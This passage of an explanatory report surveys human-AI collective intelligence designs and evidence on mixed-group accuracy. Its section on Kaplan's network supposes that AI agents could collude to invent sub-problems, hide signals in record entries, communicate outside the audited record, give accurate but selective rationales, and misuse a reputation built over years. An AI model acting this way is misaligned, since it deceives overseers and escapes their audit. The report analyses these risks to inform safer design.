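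A few months earlier, Schumann, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Collective Intelligence (CCI) using Hyperchat AI in an Authentic Forecasting Task*, had groups of about 24 fans predict the winners of 59 baseball games. The groups were right in 78 per cent of the 27 games where they expected a win by at least 1.5 runs, which the study counted as high-confidence forecasts. Betting odds implied 57 per cent for those games. In the other 32 games, the groups were right only 41 per cent of the time, when the odds implied 53. Across all 59 games they got 34 right, or about 58 per cent, barely better than the roughly 55 per cent the odds implied. The method may still be good at separating strong forecasts from weak ones.

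The researchers conclude from both studies that lively discussion makes a group more accurate, but the baseball results fit that conclusion only for high-confidence forecasts. Groups got 88 per cent of those right when people exchanged more messages than average and 64 per cent when they exchanged fewer. For low-confidence forecasts, they got 31 per cent right after livelier discussions and 47 per cent after quieter ones. The researchers suggest that continued division after a vigorous debate is a sign of a bad forecast. That is plausible, but each percentage is based on only 11 to 19 games, and somebody should test the explanation on new games before relying on it.

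### What participants preferred

Answers to questions about values can't be checked against a final score. Of these studies, *Conversational Swarm Intelligence (CSI) Enables Rapid Group Insights* (Rosenberg, Willcox and Schumann, 2023) comes closest to examining such a question. It reports a discussion among 81 American voters from one party, and the company's later papers give the topic as the Republican presidential primary. Within six minutes the group had settled on a preferred candidate and produced more than 200 reasons for the choice. This shows that a large group can reach a political preference quickly, but not that the voters would have chosen the same candidate after longer thought, or that those who favoured someone else felt fairly heard. Everyone also belonged to the same party, so the group avoided the deepest disagreements.

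*Conversational Swarm Intelligence, a Pilot Study* (2023) found that people in linked rooms contributed 30 per cent more than people in one large chat room, and that the amount each person contributed varied slightly less. In a later study with groups of 48, the gap between the most and least talkative people was 37 per cent smaller in linked rooms. These results are useful because a system meant to gather everyone's values needs quiet people to speak, but the number of messages a person writes is a poor measure of their influence.

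In *Large-Scale Group Brainstorming and Deliberation Using Swarm Intelligence and Generative AI*, Rosenberg, Schumann and colleagues asked people whether they preferred brainstorming in linked rooms or in a single chat room. Two groups of about 75 people had 12 minutes to think of new products that a company could make from unsold traffic cones, and another 12 to do the same for toilet plungers. Each group used linked rooms for one task and a single chat room for the other, with the order reversed for the second group. Of the 147 people who completed the survey, 75 per cent preferred the linked rooms overall, and more than 80 per cent felt more heard in them.

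Feeling heard matters because people who feel ignored may not accept the group's decision. But the researchers did not compare the quality of the ideas. They also compared the linked rooms with a chat room of 75 people, which Rosenberg says is far too big for conversation. People might have been just as happy in fifteen separate rooms without AI.

### Agents that bring in facts

A contributor agent adds information that nobody in the room has mentioned. Rosenberg and colleagues keep this agent separate from the surrogate so that people can tell whether a point came from another person or from an AI. Each room has its own contributor, or several with different expertise. In principle, the rooms receive different facts, and only those that people find useful spread to other rooms.

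In the first test, groups of 25 people in five linked rooms picked fantasy baseball teams for a public contest over ten weeks. The groups finished on average in the 73rd percentile, while their members averaged the 50th. Rosenberg's chapter presents this as validation of the mixed human and AI method. It also reports that 87 per cent of participants thought the "Infobots", which answered questions from a store of baseball statistics, had made their decisions stronger. The abstract reproduced in The Living Library's *Conversational Swarms of Humans and AI Agents enable Hybrid Collaborative Decision-making* puts the share of satisfied participants at 85 per cent. But only half the trials included an Infobot, and according to the abstract, groups that had one scored only slightly higher, a difference that was not statistically significant. The 73rd percentile result is therefore evidence for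 linked conversation, but little evidence about the effect of AI contributors. Discussions with an Infobot were more balanced, possibly because people who had facts to hand felt able to speak up.

Schumann, Bader and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings*, ran a stronger test with Scout, an agent that offers information without being asked. Scout reads the discussion and scores how urgently the group needs information. It then searches the web and waits for a suitable moment to post a short message with its source. Rooms of four or five fans made forecasts for 34 baseball games. Half the rooms had Scout for each question, and the researchers swapped the halves after every question so that they could compare each room with itself.

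With Scout, the rooms picked the winner correctly in 42 of 55 forecasts (76 per cent), compared with 33 of 55 (60 per cent) without it. The 55 forecasts were not independent, because several rooms forecast each game, but a statistical model that allows for this also found that Scout reduced the rooms' errors by about a quarter. When rooms forecast the two teams' total runs, Scout made no measurable difference, and they did worse than chance with or without it. The researchers suspect that the fans knew too little about run totals to use the facts.

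One exchange shows how an agent can help without choosing for people. People in one room strongly favoured the Boston Red Sox over the San Francisco Giants, and Scout posted that the Giants' pitcher had done well in recent games. They still picked Boston afterwards, but by only one or two runs, and Boston won by two.

Scout wrote 18 per cent of the messages in its rooms, and people wrote as many messages as they did without it. But nobody asked Scout to forecast the games alone. It could search the whole web, so it might have predicted the winners just as well without the fans. This omission is important for a plan that depends on keeping people in the network. Participants' opinions do not settle the matter either, because 77 per cent said their groups had forecast better with Scout, including on days when half of the questions were of the kind where it made no difference. A later section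 covers the wider evidence on whether mixed groups beat their best member.

### Larger networks and past discussions

The company has published designs for much larger networks. For thousands of people, Rosenberg and colleagues propose groups of groups, with a matching engine at each level that selects which points move up, down or across. They say they have validated the single-level system with hundreds of people at once. In the multi-level design, an argument might pass through several summaries before it reached most participants.

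Time zones make it hard to bring so many people together, so Rosenberg also proposes successive batches. For example, a hundred people talk on Monday and another hundred on Tuesday, with an extra surrogate in each Tuesday room to present Monday's views. Because Tuesday's group is large and split into many rooms, he expects early opinions to influence people less than they do in an online forum. He suggests that if the first batch is large enough, later ones could consist of a single room or even a single person.

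That person would talk to a Pluribus Agent, Rosenberg's name for an animated character that speaks for the whole past discussion. A manager could interview it or argue with it. Rosenberg suggests that if contributors had also taken part, the agent could embody a collective superintelligence that outperforms all its members.

The Pluribus Agent raises a problem for continuous value integration. A manager might ask it about something the group never discussed, and a language model would then have to guess what the participants would have said, without them there to correct it. Participants could also hear a new argument and change their minds within days, but the agent would keep presenting their old views unless the company regularly brought the original participants back.

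### What gets lost between rooms

People learn about the discussions in other rooms only through a surrogate's summaries. If the language model tends to leave out certain kinds of points, the whole group will tend to overlook them. The model might drop an argument because only one person made it, because it was long or oddly phrased, or because it relied on a personal story that made little sense without the details.

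A surrogate has to leave out most of what people say. In the brainstorming study, agents passed ideas every 30 to 60 seconds, so in 12 minutes a room received at most about 24 messages from 70 people in 14 other rooms. Minorities depend on these summaries more than majorities do. If ten people out of a hundred hold a view and the software randomly assigns people to rooms of seven, nearly half the rooms will have none of the ten. Most people in those rooms will encounter the view only through the surrogate's summary.

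Human note-takers make mistakes too, but different people miss different things. Fourteen surrogates that run on the same language model are likely to miss the same things, so their errors will not cancel out as the errors in the guesses at Galton's livestock fair did.

Two features of the system reduce the danger. First, the matching engine looks for points that challenge a room, so dissenting arguments have a better chance of spreading than in the 2023 design, where agents repeated each room's most popular choices. Second, the software scores what each participant wrote, so the final result does not depend on the summaries alone. A minority whose arguments never left their rooms would still count in the total, but they would have lost the chance to persuade people in other rooms, and the model's estimate of their support could also be wrong.

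The IQ study gives some evidence that linked groups can adopt unpopular answers. On the harder half of the questions, individuals chose the right answer 29.5 per cent of the time, while the linked groups did so 70.1 per cent of the time. The groups must often have adopted answers that few of their members would have reached alone. But a person who spots the pattern in a puzzle can point to it, and others can check. Someone who thinks a plan is unfair to dialysis patients has no such proof, and their argument may not persuade others if a summary leaves out the details.

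The estimation, IQ and basketball studies scored final answers but didn't check how faithfully the surrogates had reported what people wrote. This would be fairly easy to check, since the software stores every argument that participants make. Researchers could plant the same objection in several discussions, varying whether it appeared as a popular view or one person's and whether it was worded confidently or hesitantly, and count how often it reached other rooms. They could also show each summary to the person who made the original point and ask whether it was fair. The company could build that second test into the product by letting people correct a summary before it leaves the room, though even a few corrections would take up much of a five-minute discussion.

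## Dividing problems among people and AI agents on a shared network

Rosenberg's linked rooms suit questions that a group can talk through in a few minutes, while Kaplan designed his network for problems that take many steps and many kinds of expertise. People and AI agents would work on a shared problem tree that splits one main problem into smaller ones, and software would record every goal, step and result in a common format. Most agents would be existing language models that people had customised. Kaplan argues that nobody needs to understand what goes on inside these agents as long as people can inspect the work the agents do together.

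### Problem solving as a search

The design rests on a theory by two founders of AI, Allen Newell and Kaplan's teacher Herbert Simon. They described problem solving as a search through a "problem space". A state is the situation at one moment, an operator is an action that turns one state into another, and a goal is what the solver is trying to reach. The solver also needs a way to judge whether a step brings it closer to the goal.

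The Tower of Hanoi puzzle is a simple example. Three discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, and the player has to move them all to another peg, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The 27 permitted arrangements are the states, and each legal move is an operator. The largest disc can't move until the other two are on the spare peg, so getting them there becomes a sub-goal. That takes three moves, moving the largest disc takes one, and putting the other two back on top takes three more.

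Most problems have too many states for anyone to try them all. If every step offers ten choices and a solution takes six steps, there are a million possible sequences. But if someone can split the problem into two halves of three steps each, each half has only 1,000 sequences, or 2,000 in total. This reduction depends on the halves being independent. If a choice in one half changes what works in the other, solutions that work separately can fail when combined.

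Kaplan wants people and machines to use this theory as a common language. In the abstract of a conference paper, printed in AGI-24's *Accepted papers* (2024), he calls it a universal framework that lets people and AI agents communicate "efficiently, effectively, and safely". A common format should make communication more efficient because an agent can pick up a half-finished problem without anyone explaining it again. Whether it makes communication safe depends on what people can learn from the record.

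### One problem on the network

Kaplan's *WorldThink White Paper* (2018) described how such a network would work. WorldThink was to run on Ethereum, a blockchain. A blockchain is a ledger copied across many computers so that nobody can quietly alter it. Clients would pay in digital tokens, and programs called smart contracts would distribute the payments automatically.

Suppose a council wants to spend less on school buses.

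1. The council posts the problem. It offers 10,000 tokens, sets a deadline and defines success: costs must fall by 10 per cent, and no child's bus ride may last longer than 45 minutes. It also decides what qualifications solvers need and which parts of the work are confidential.
2. Someone splits it. The council can do this itself or leave it to the solvers. A transport planner takes on the whole plan but doesn't know how many pupils use each stop, so she posts that as a sub-problem and offers 1,000 tokens from her share of the reward.
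3. People and agents choose what to work on. They go where the rewards look good, and software uses their track records to match them to problems. An AI agent counts the pupils, and a retired driver lists the roads where a bus has to reverse. The first valid answer to each sub-problem moves the work forward.
4. They record each step. A solver must name the goal that the step serves and the action taken. One entry might be "close stops with fewer than five pupils", in service of the goal "reduce mileage".
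5. The solvers choose between rival plans by voting. They can stake tokens on their choice, and a proprietary formula weighs votes, stakes and reputations. Anyone who backed a plan that fails the council's criteria loses their stake, while those who backed a successful one get an extra share of the reward.
6. Software checks the finished plan against the council's criteria. If the council accepts it, smart contracts pay everyone who contributed.
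7. Other councils reuse the plan, or parts of it, and the people who solved those parts receive royalties.

In 2018 Kaplan thought machines could rarely turn a vague problem into a well-defined one, so he gave this job to people. Language models have since made that division less certain. Coin Insider's *AGI Architecture Takes Human-Centred Approach for Collaborative Future* describes a patented design that closely resembles one of Kaplan's later applications, *Human-Centered AGI*. Its AI agents use language models to translate ordinary language into the problem-solving format, and a blockchain again stores every step.

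None of the seven steps includes an ethical check. The software tests a plan only against the client's criteria. In his 2024 white paper, Kaplan promises "numerous safety features" and a vote on the ethics of the whole system, but he does not describe a check on individual steps. Such a check would be easy to add, because each step already has a stated goal, which software could compare with a list of forbidden goals.

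### How people's values would enter

Kaplan offers people several ways to pass on their values, including training their own agents. A nurse who teaches an agent to plan a ward's shifts would probably also teach it, without meaning to, what she considers a fair rota. Kaplan and David Guerra have applied for a patent on personalised agents that can improve themselves. Coin Insider's *New Patent for Personalised SuperIntelligence (PSI) Ensures Safer AI Development* describes the application as a framework for letting these agents operate safely inside a larger system. The nurse's values would survive only if her agent preserved them each time it improved itself.

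People also bring in values by doing the work. Kaplan uses the example of a self-driving car that must either hit a child or swerve and endanger its passengers. He proposes collecting the decisions of millions of human drivers in a structured form and looking for patterns that could guide the car. This would give the car values that people act on, including some they would be ashamed of, since drivers also speed and tailgate.

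Finally, participants can vote on the system's ethics. Kaplan also gives participants' AI agents a vote but does not say whether someone with a thousand agents would have more influence than someone with one. A later section compares voting rules.

WorldThink's payments could work against all this. A solver might think a bus plan unfair but expect the council to accept it. She would earn more by voting for it than for a fairer plan that the council might reject, so the vote would reflect what solvers expect the client to accept. Clients can also attach larger rewards to the lines of work they prefer, and solvers will tend to choose those.

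Royalties create a bigger problem. Kaplan expected machines to train on the growing store of solved problems and gradually take over the common ones. He saw it as an advantage that steady royalties would encourage solvers to produce solutions machines could repeat. But if human values enter the network through human work, the network would be paying people to automate the work that supplies those values.

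### Opaque agents on a transparent network

Kaplan accepts that nobody can fully explain how a large language model reaches an answer, but he doesn't think people need an explanation to build a safe network. Nobody can read another person's brain either, yet people live together in reasonable safety because laws regulate what they do. He argues that individual agents can similarly be black boxes if their joint problem solving follows predictable rules and people can audit it.

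For some kinds of work this is right. In 1956 Simon, Newell and Cliff Shaw presented the Logic Theorist, a program that found a proof Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had not thought of. Anyone who understood the logic could check the proof without knowing how the program had found it. The council could likewise add up the mileage in a bus plan, no matter who drew the routes. Splitting a problem also exposes intermediate results that a single large model might not show.

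Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*, thought that general AI made up of many agents might be easier to interpret than a single system. But he thought it might be harder to fine-tune, which means training a model further to correct its behaviour. If twenty agents contributed to a bad plan, developers would have to work out which of them to correct, and each may have done its own part well.

The analogy with law is weaker than it looks, because law does more than regulate visible conduct. Courts ask what people intended, and they punish a planned killing more severely than an accident. Lawyers can question a witness whose story is too neat. Most people also fear prison or disgrace, while the owner of an agent that loses its reputation may replace it with a fresh copy. Police officers and judges are roughly as clever as the people they deal with, but Kaplan wants his network to stay safe when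 its agents are faster and cleverer than anyone supervising them. And for jobs in which one person could do enormous damage, such as flying an airliner, society screens and tests people before they start rather than relying on punishing misconduct afterwards.

Kaplan also infers too quickly that a transparent system is predictable. WorldThink's rules specify the form of each step but not its content, so knowing them isn't enough to predict what the system will do. Similarly, in chess every move is public and the rules fit on a page, but a beginner who follows the whole game still can't predict how a grandmaster will win.

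People then have to review the record of the agents' work. If a million agents each took one step a minute and a person needed ten seconds to review a step, it would take about 167,000 people working without a break to keep up. Inspectors could review a random sample instead, which would be likely to catch frequent faults but could easily miss a single disastrous decision. A sample of one step in a thousand has about a 63 per cent chance of catching a fault that occurs a thousand times, but only a 0.1 per cent chance of catching one that occurs once.

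The public might also be unable to audit some of the record. The 2018 design would let clients keep parts of a problem or its solution confidential and, in some applications, encrypt their data. Businesses would probably insist on this, but a client with bad intentions could use it to hide evidence of them.

### How a well-documented network could fail

An agent writes its own entries in the record, and an accurate entry can leave out the reason for a decision. Suppose an agent closes the school bus stop on Mill Lane and correctly records that this reduces mileage. Closing any of a dozen other stops would have done the same. The agent may have chosen Mill Lane because families there rarely filled in the online survey it used to count pupils. An auditor would find a sensible goal and a correct calculation, and would have no reason to look further.

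Agents can also coordinate in ways the record doesn't show. Any agent with internet access could send messages that never reach the problem tree, and agents could in principle hide signals in the wording of ordinary entries. Even without communicating, a thousand agents built on the same language model may all make the same mistake, like Rosenberg's surrogates. Their votes would then look like a broad consensus but be closer to a single opinion.

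*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) classifies failures among AI agents as miscoordination, conflict or collusion. Each could happen among agents working on the bus problem.

- In miscoordination, agents want the same thing but their actions don't fit together. One agent designs routes for a school day that starts at 8.30, while another saves money by moving the start to 9.10.
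- In conflict, agents want different things and do damage by competing. Because the first valid answer wins, an agent might keep a useful finding to itself until it could claim the whole reward.
- In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't. Two agents could post unnecessary sub-problems for each other to solve and split the council's tokens.

A readable record would help most with miscoordination, since anyone who compared the two entries would notice the different start times. It would help less with collusion, because sub-problems that two agents had invented would look much like real ones. Hammond and colleagues also list factors that make such failures more likely, and selection pressure is especially relevant here. WorldThink would send more work to agents whose solutions clients had accepted. After many rounds, the busiest agents would be those best at getting their solutions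 accepted, and they might not be the most honest or careful.

Harmless steps can also add up to a harmful whole. Suppose the solvers planning the buses decide to close stops with fewer than five pupils, avoid roads where a bus has to reverse, and drop any stop that would push a ride over 45 minutes. Each decision is reasonable and would pass a check for forbidden goals. But the small housing estates on the edge of town have few pupils, narrow roads and long journeys, so together the three rules remove every stop that serves them, and the children with the longest rides lose their bus. The plan still meets the council's criteria, because costs have fallen by 10 per cent and no remaining ride lasts longer than 45 minutes.

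The record contains every step, but to find the harm someone would have to compare the finished plan with a map of where children live, and the council never asked for that. Parents on the estates would notice the harm at once, but the council restricted the work to qualified solvers, and software matched the problem to people with transport experience.

A malicious client could do the same thing on purpose. Someone who wanted to stalk a former partner could ask one solver which gyms near a certain address open early, another which bus routes serve them, and a third which building appears in a photograph. None of the solvers would have a reason to refuse. Even a fully transparent record of each request would not protect the former partner unless someone linked the three.

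### How Kaplan might reply

Besides transparency, Kaplan relies on reputations, which his software would calculate from each participant's full record of past work. An agent that repeatedly padded problems or produced unfair plans would lose work once people noticed the pattern. But an agent could behave well for years, then misuse its good reputation when the stakes were high enough. Kaplan promises policing mechanisms that might catch such an agent, but his white paper gives no details.

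He could also argue that if companies are going to build very capable AI anyway, his network is at least better than one enormous model that leaves no record, because the network leaves one and is therefore easier to investigate. He worked on software quality before AI safety, and in both he applies the principle that designing faults out of a system is cheaper and more effective than looking for them afterwards. This is a reasonable argument for recording agents' work, but it does not establish the much stronger claim that the network would remain safe after people could no longer keep up.

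He has already conceded that values could change later, and this matters more given his plan for automation. If machines learn from past solutions and take over more of the work, people will make fewer decisions each year, and the network will depend increasingly on its procedures for updating values, which would have to work best when people were contributing least.

### Sharing beliefs instead of tasks

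Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, propose a network in which people and machines exchange beliefs. All were affiliated with VERSES, an AI company, so they too have a commercial interest in their design. The design is based on active inference, a theory in which an intelligent system keeps a model of the world, updates it with new evidence, and acts both to get what it prefers and to reduce its uncertainty.

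Friston and colleagues give the example of a person in a dark room who slowly works out by touch that there is an elephant in it. Six people who call out what they are touching reach the same conclusion sooner, provided that they all know what a trunk is. Suppose two of them start out thinking an elephant is as likely to be there as not. One feels what seems to be a leg, which is four times as likely if there is an elephant as if there isn't, and the other feels what seems to be a trunk, which is five times as likely. Together their evidence raises the odds of an elephant to 20 to one, or about 95 per cent. But if the second person had only repeated what the first said, the odds should have stayed at four to one. To avoid counting the same evidence twice, Friston and colleagues want every message to include its origin as well as a measure of uncertainty.

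In principle, each agent would listen to the messages it expected to be most informative. Friston and colleagues acknowledge that agents with preferences about whom they talk to can form echo chambers.

Kaplan allows opaque agents but makes their joint work transparent, while Friston and colleagues want the agents themselves to be transparent. Each agent would have an explicit model that people could query, and investigators could trace how it had reached a conclusion. That would help with the stop on Mill Lane, because an auditor could ask for the agent's estimate of how many pupils lived there and how uncertain that estimate was.

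People who share beliefs can still disagree about values, however. Two people can agree that there is an elephant in the room and still disagree about whether to leave it alone. In active inference, an agent's preferences are part of its own model, and agents can learn about each other's preferences without adopting them. Friston and colleagues want agents that can take another's perspective and a network that protects people's individuality. They accept that technical design alone cannot prevent bias or abuses of power, and expect to need regulation and new social policies.

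"Generative collective intelligence", which Kehler, Page and colleagues proposed in 2025, gives more attention to how groups decide what they prefer. AI agents take part in the discussion, and other AI software stores and organises what the group knows. People compare proposals in pairs, and the software uses their choices to place the proposals on a scale. If 75 out of 100 people prefer plan A to plan B, but only 55 prefer B to C, the scale puts A well ahead of B, and B only slightly ahead of C. This lets people bring in their priorities throughout the work, as Kaplan also wants, but they cannot tell from the ranking whether the agents that wrote the proposals left something out.

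### What has been built

Kaplan's company built a large system for collecting people's judgments. He says that by 2018 the system had gathered more than 85 million opinions about the stock market from more than 3.5 million private investors, and that the company sold the resulting trading signals. He reports that one of the company's investment strategies returned 17.5 per cent after fees in 2017, while a benchmark for similar funds returned 1.73 per cent. In his later white paper, he adds that the system powered a hedge fund that ranked in the top ten in 2018.

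These are the company's own figures for one strategy over a short period. More importantly, the system was a poll in which algorithms combined investors' opinions. Nobody split up a problem or built on another person's step. Kaplan stresses that combining answers is "quite different" from coordinating people on a complex problem, so the poll's good results are weak evidence about the network.

WorldThink was a plan to build the network. Kaplan promised a full specification once he had funding, the protocol six months later, and applications by other companies within two years. iQ Company's *Research* states that the company later extended its early designs to AI agents and to problems "in any domain", but gives no test results. It describes the company's recent publications, including Kaplan's 2025 conference paper *Designing Safe SuperIntelligence*, as architectural research.

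Patents do not show that such a network would work safely at scale. iQ Company's *AI & AGI Patents Pending* lists a United States patent on distributed problem solving, granted in 2006, and ten pending applications on advanced AI. These include *System and Methods for Safe Alignment of SuperIntelligence* and a plan for "planetary intelligence", in which many such networks would work together. Kaplan argues that an American patent shows that an invention is technically feasible, but examiners normally judge an invention from its written description. They do not ask for a working model or test whether millions of people and agents could use it safely.

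Friston and colleagues are more open about how much work remains. In their roadmap, they rate the theory of shared intelligence as "established", but call both a proof of principle and large-scale use "aspirational", with a timeframe of eight years.

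## Whether mixed groups outperform their best member

Rosenberg's standard requires a superintelligent network to outperform every member, including its best AI. Nobody has run Kaplan's network at scale, so the evidence comes from much smaller groups, usually one person working with one program. The standard also becomes harder to meet whenever a company releases a stronger model, because that model can join the network and become its best member.

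### Three baselines

Researchers can compare a mixed group with its average member, its best person or its best AI working alone. Suppose three people and an AI each answer the same 100 questions. The people get 60, 70 and 80 right, and the AI gets 90. They then answer as a group, which accepts the AI's answer unless the people are sure it is wrong. When the people overrule the AI, they correct four of its mistakes but replace ten of its right answers with wrong ones. The group scores 90 + 4 − 10 = 84, which is better than its average member (75) and its best person (80) but worse than the AI alone (90).

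The best member's score is an unreliable baseline because luck partly determines who scores highest. If a hundred people each have a 60 per cent chance of getting any question right, the top scorer on a 50-question test will typically get about 77 per cent. A fair comparison uses one set of questions to identify the best member and another to compare that person with the group.

A group can always match its best member by copying that member's answers. When it does worse, the others either didn't know which member was best or didn't want to follow that member.

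### Experiments up to 2023

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled the main evidence to that date, 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 effect sizes, each the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores.

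Combinations of people and AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the two, the people or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), which is equivalent to about three and a half points on an IQ scale with a standard deviation of 15. The people's score in such experiments is normally an average over participants, so the best person would have been even harder to beat.

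The average hides large differences:

| Type of case | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 |
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |

The gain on creative tasks is based on 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The last two rows matter more for a network that keeps adding stronger models. In one set of experiments, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. On bird photographs, people scored 81 per cent, the AI again scored 73 per cent, and together they scored 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good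 at judging when to trust the machine. In more than 95 per cent of the systems they covered, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are weak evidence about other arrangements.

The loss also varied over time. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the same analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022 and 2023.

### Newer models

The same pattern appears with generative AI, although there was reason to hope that language models would make better partners than the older, specialised AI used in most of those experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the exercise for generative AI alone, with almost no overlap in studies. Combinations again did better than people alone, this time by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35. Excluding eight outlying experiments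 reduces the shortfall to 0.20.

The first of these figures comes from 451 experiments and the second from only 54, because most researchers, like Unanimous AI in most of its studies, never tested the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and humans checked only 30 papers at each stage. The agreement with the 2024 result is reassuring, but both analyses may not reflect what the newest models can do, because peer review takes time.

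In the 2026 analysis, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This supports the general idea of Kaplan's problem tree, though Vaccaro and colleagues treat the finding as exploratory because the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run in April 2026, in which 101 American doctors wrote treatment plans for cases that a generalist would normally refer to a specialist. Each doctor handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but the plans still scored below those of leading models working alone. On average the doctors sent the assistant fewer than two messages per case, and they often left its good suggestions out. If they had added every recommendation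 it gave them, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they actually wrote and the assistant's own. The doctors therefore knew things that the assistant had missed, and most of the shortfall came from how they combined their knowledge with its advice.

### Why statistical combination can work

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined diagnoses from doctors and AI without any conversation between them. They took more than 40,000 diagnoses that doctors had already made on 2,133 written cases and asked five language models to diagnose the same cases. A formula then merged the ranked lists of diagnoses, giving more weight to sources that had been accurate on a separate set of cases. Adding one doctor improved every model's accuracy, even though most of the models were more accurate than the average doctor.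 Mixed groups also beat groups of only doctors or only models.

The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual doctor named it between 30 and 38 per cent of the time. Correct answers accumulated because the wrong ones were spread over thousands of possible diseases. This is the best evidence here that a mixed group can beat its strongest member. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the doctors added least to the strongest of them. Zöller and colleagues also warn that their cases, selected by an editorial board, may exaggerate the benefit in ordinary practice.

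People who are less accurate than an AI can still improve its answers by voting with it, but they can make a better AI's answers worse. Suppose two people and an AI decide a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and their errors are independent. Each person is right 70 per cent of the time. Both people are right 49 per cent of the time, and the group is then correct whatever the AI answers. Exactly one is right 42 per cent of the time, and the AI's vote then decides. If the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, the group is right 0.49 + 0.42 × 0.80 = 82.6 per cent of the time. If the AI is right 90 per cent of the time, the group is right only 86.8 per cent of the time. The group does worse than the AI alone once the AI's accuracy exceeds about 84.5 per cent.

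Weighting the votes would solve this if someone knew the right weights. People who receive AI advice have to judge those weights themselves, and they do it badly. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examined ten sets of decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. People adopted correct AI advice that contradicted their own judgment only 34 per cent of the time. They rejected wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, but mostly because they tended to reject any advice that contradicted them.

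Berger and colleagues therefore recommend that the person and the AI judge separately, with a second person settling disagreements without seeing the AI's answer. This beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall, but it did not always beat the AI alone. In every 100 cases, the AI contradicted the first person correctly about 21 times and incorrectly about 13 times. The second person sided with the AI in 71 per cent of the disputes where it was right and against it in 47 per cent of those where it was wrong, which settles about 21 of the 34 disputes correctly. Simply accepting the AI's answer would also have settled 21 correctly, so by this rough estimate the group was only as accurate as the AI alone.

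Practice might help people judge when to defer. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the original meta-analysis and found tentative evidence of better results where participants learned afterwards whether they had been right. Explanations from the AI were associated with gains when people also got this feedback, and with losses when they did not. A network could easily provide such feedback for sports forecasts, but not for decisions whose effects take ten years to appear.

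### Why a million agents may count as two

Independence matters even more when a network adds agents by the thousand. If n estimates each have error variance σ² and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² × [1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n.

Suppose n estimates each have error variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is σ²/n when ρ is zero, so errors cancel and the average keeps improving as estimates are added. It stays at σ² when ρ is one, and extra estimates don't improve the average.

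*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.588 between the errors of agents that all ran on the same Llama model. Suppose ten such agents estimate a quantity, each with an error variance of 100, or a typical error of 10 units. The variance of their average is 100 × (1 + 9 × 0.588) / 10 = 62.9, for a typical error of about 7.9. If their errors were independent, it would be 3.2. The ten agents are therefore equivalent to about 1.6 independent ones (100 / 62.9). Adding more agents hardly helps, because the variance can't fall below 58.8, and even a million would be equivalent to only 1.7 independent ones.

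Agents that run on the same model have the same training and so, like Rosenberg's surrogates, the same blind spots. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that models from different companies also make similar errors, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. It suggests that the companies train on much of the same internet text, use similar feedback methods and build similar networks. These figures overstate the models' shared faults, though, because some outcomes make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, as when a strong favourite loses an election.

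Exam questions with known answers give cleaner evidence. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote got some of these wrong because models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time.

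Mixing models still has some value. In Zöller's study, groups of models usually did at least as well as their best member, and Wu and colleagues got better treatment plans when a model reviewed the work of another company's model rather than its own. People's errors are not independent either. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, simulated committees of people working without AI were right 70.5 per cent of the time, compared with the 75.6 per cent expected if their errors had been independent. But Zöller and colleagues found that models agreed with one another more than with doctors, especially when the models were wrong. This is a reason to keep people in a network even if they are less accurate than the AI, as long as they give their judgments before the AI influences them.

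### Forecasting against human crowds

According to the history in *Foresight Arena* (2026), GPT-4 did no better in a 2023 forecasting tournament than someone who answered 50 per cent to every question. By 2024, a group of twelve models was statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. That year on ForecastBench, a regularly updated test, the best models improved when they could see a human crowd's forecasts for market questions, but they still did worse than superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The results used the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The best models scored 0.136 on their own and 0.122 with the crowd's forecasts, compared with 0.121 for the general public and 0.096 for superforecasters.

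More recent models have overtaken ordinary forecasters by a wide margin. In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), 35 people working alone had an average error score of 14.7, against 5.5 for four AI models working alone. Polymarket, a large prediction market, did better still at 3.5, though some of its traders may use AI themselves. GPT-4o, released in 2024, did as well as the much newer Gemini 3 Pro, which suggests that some recent advances in AI did not improve forecasts on these questions.

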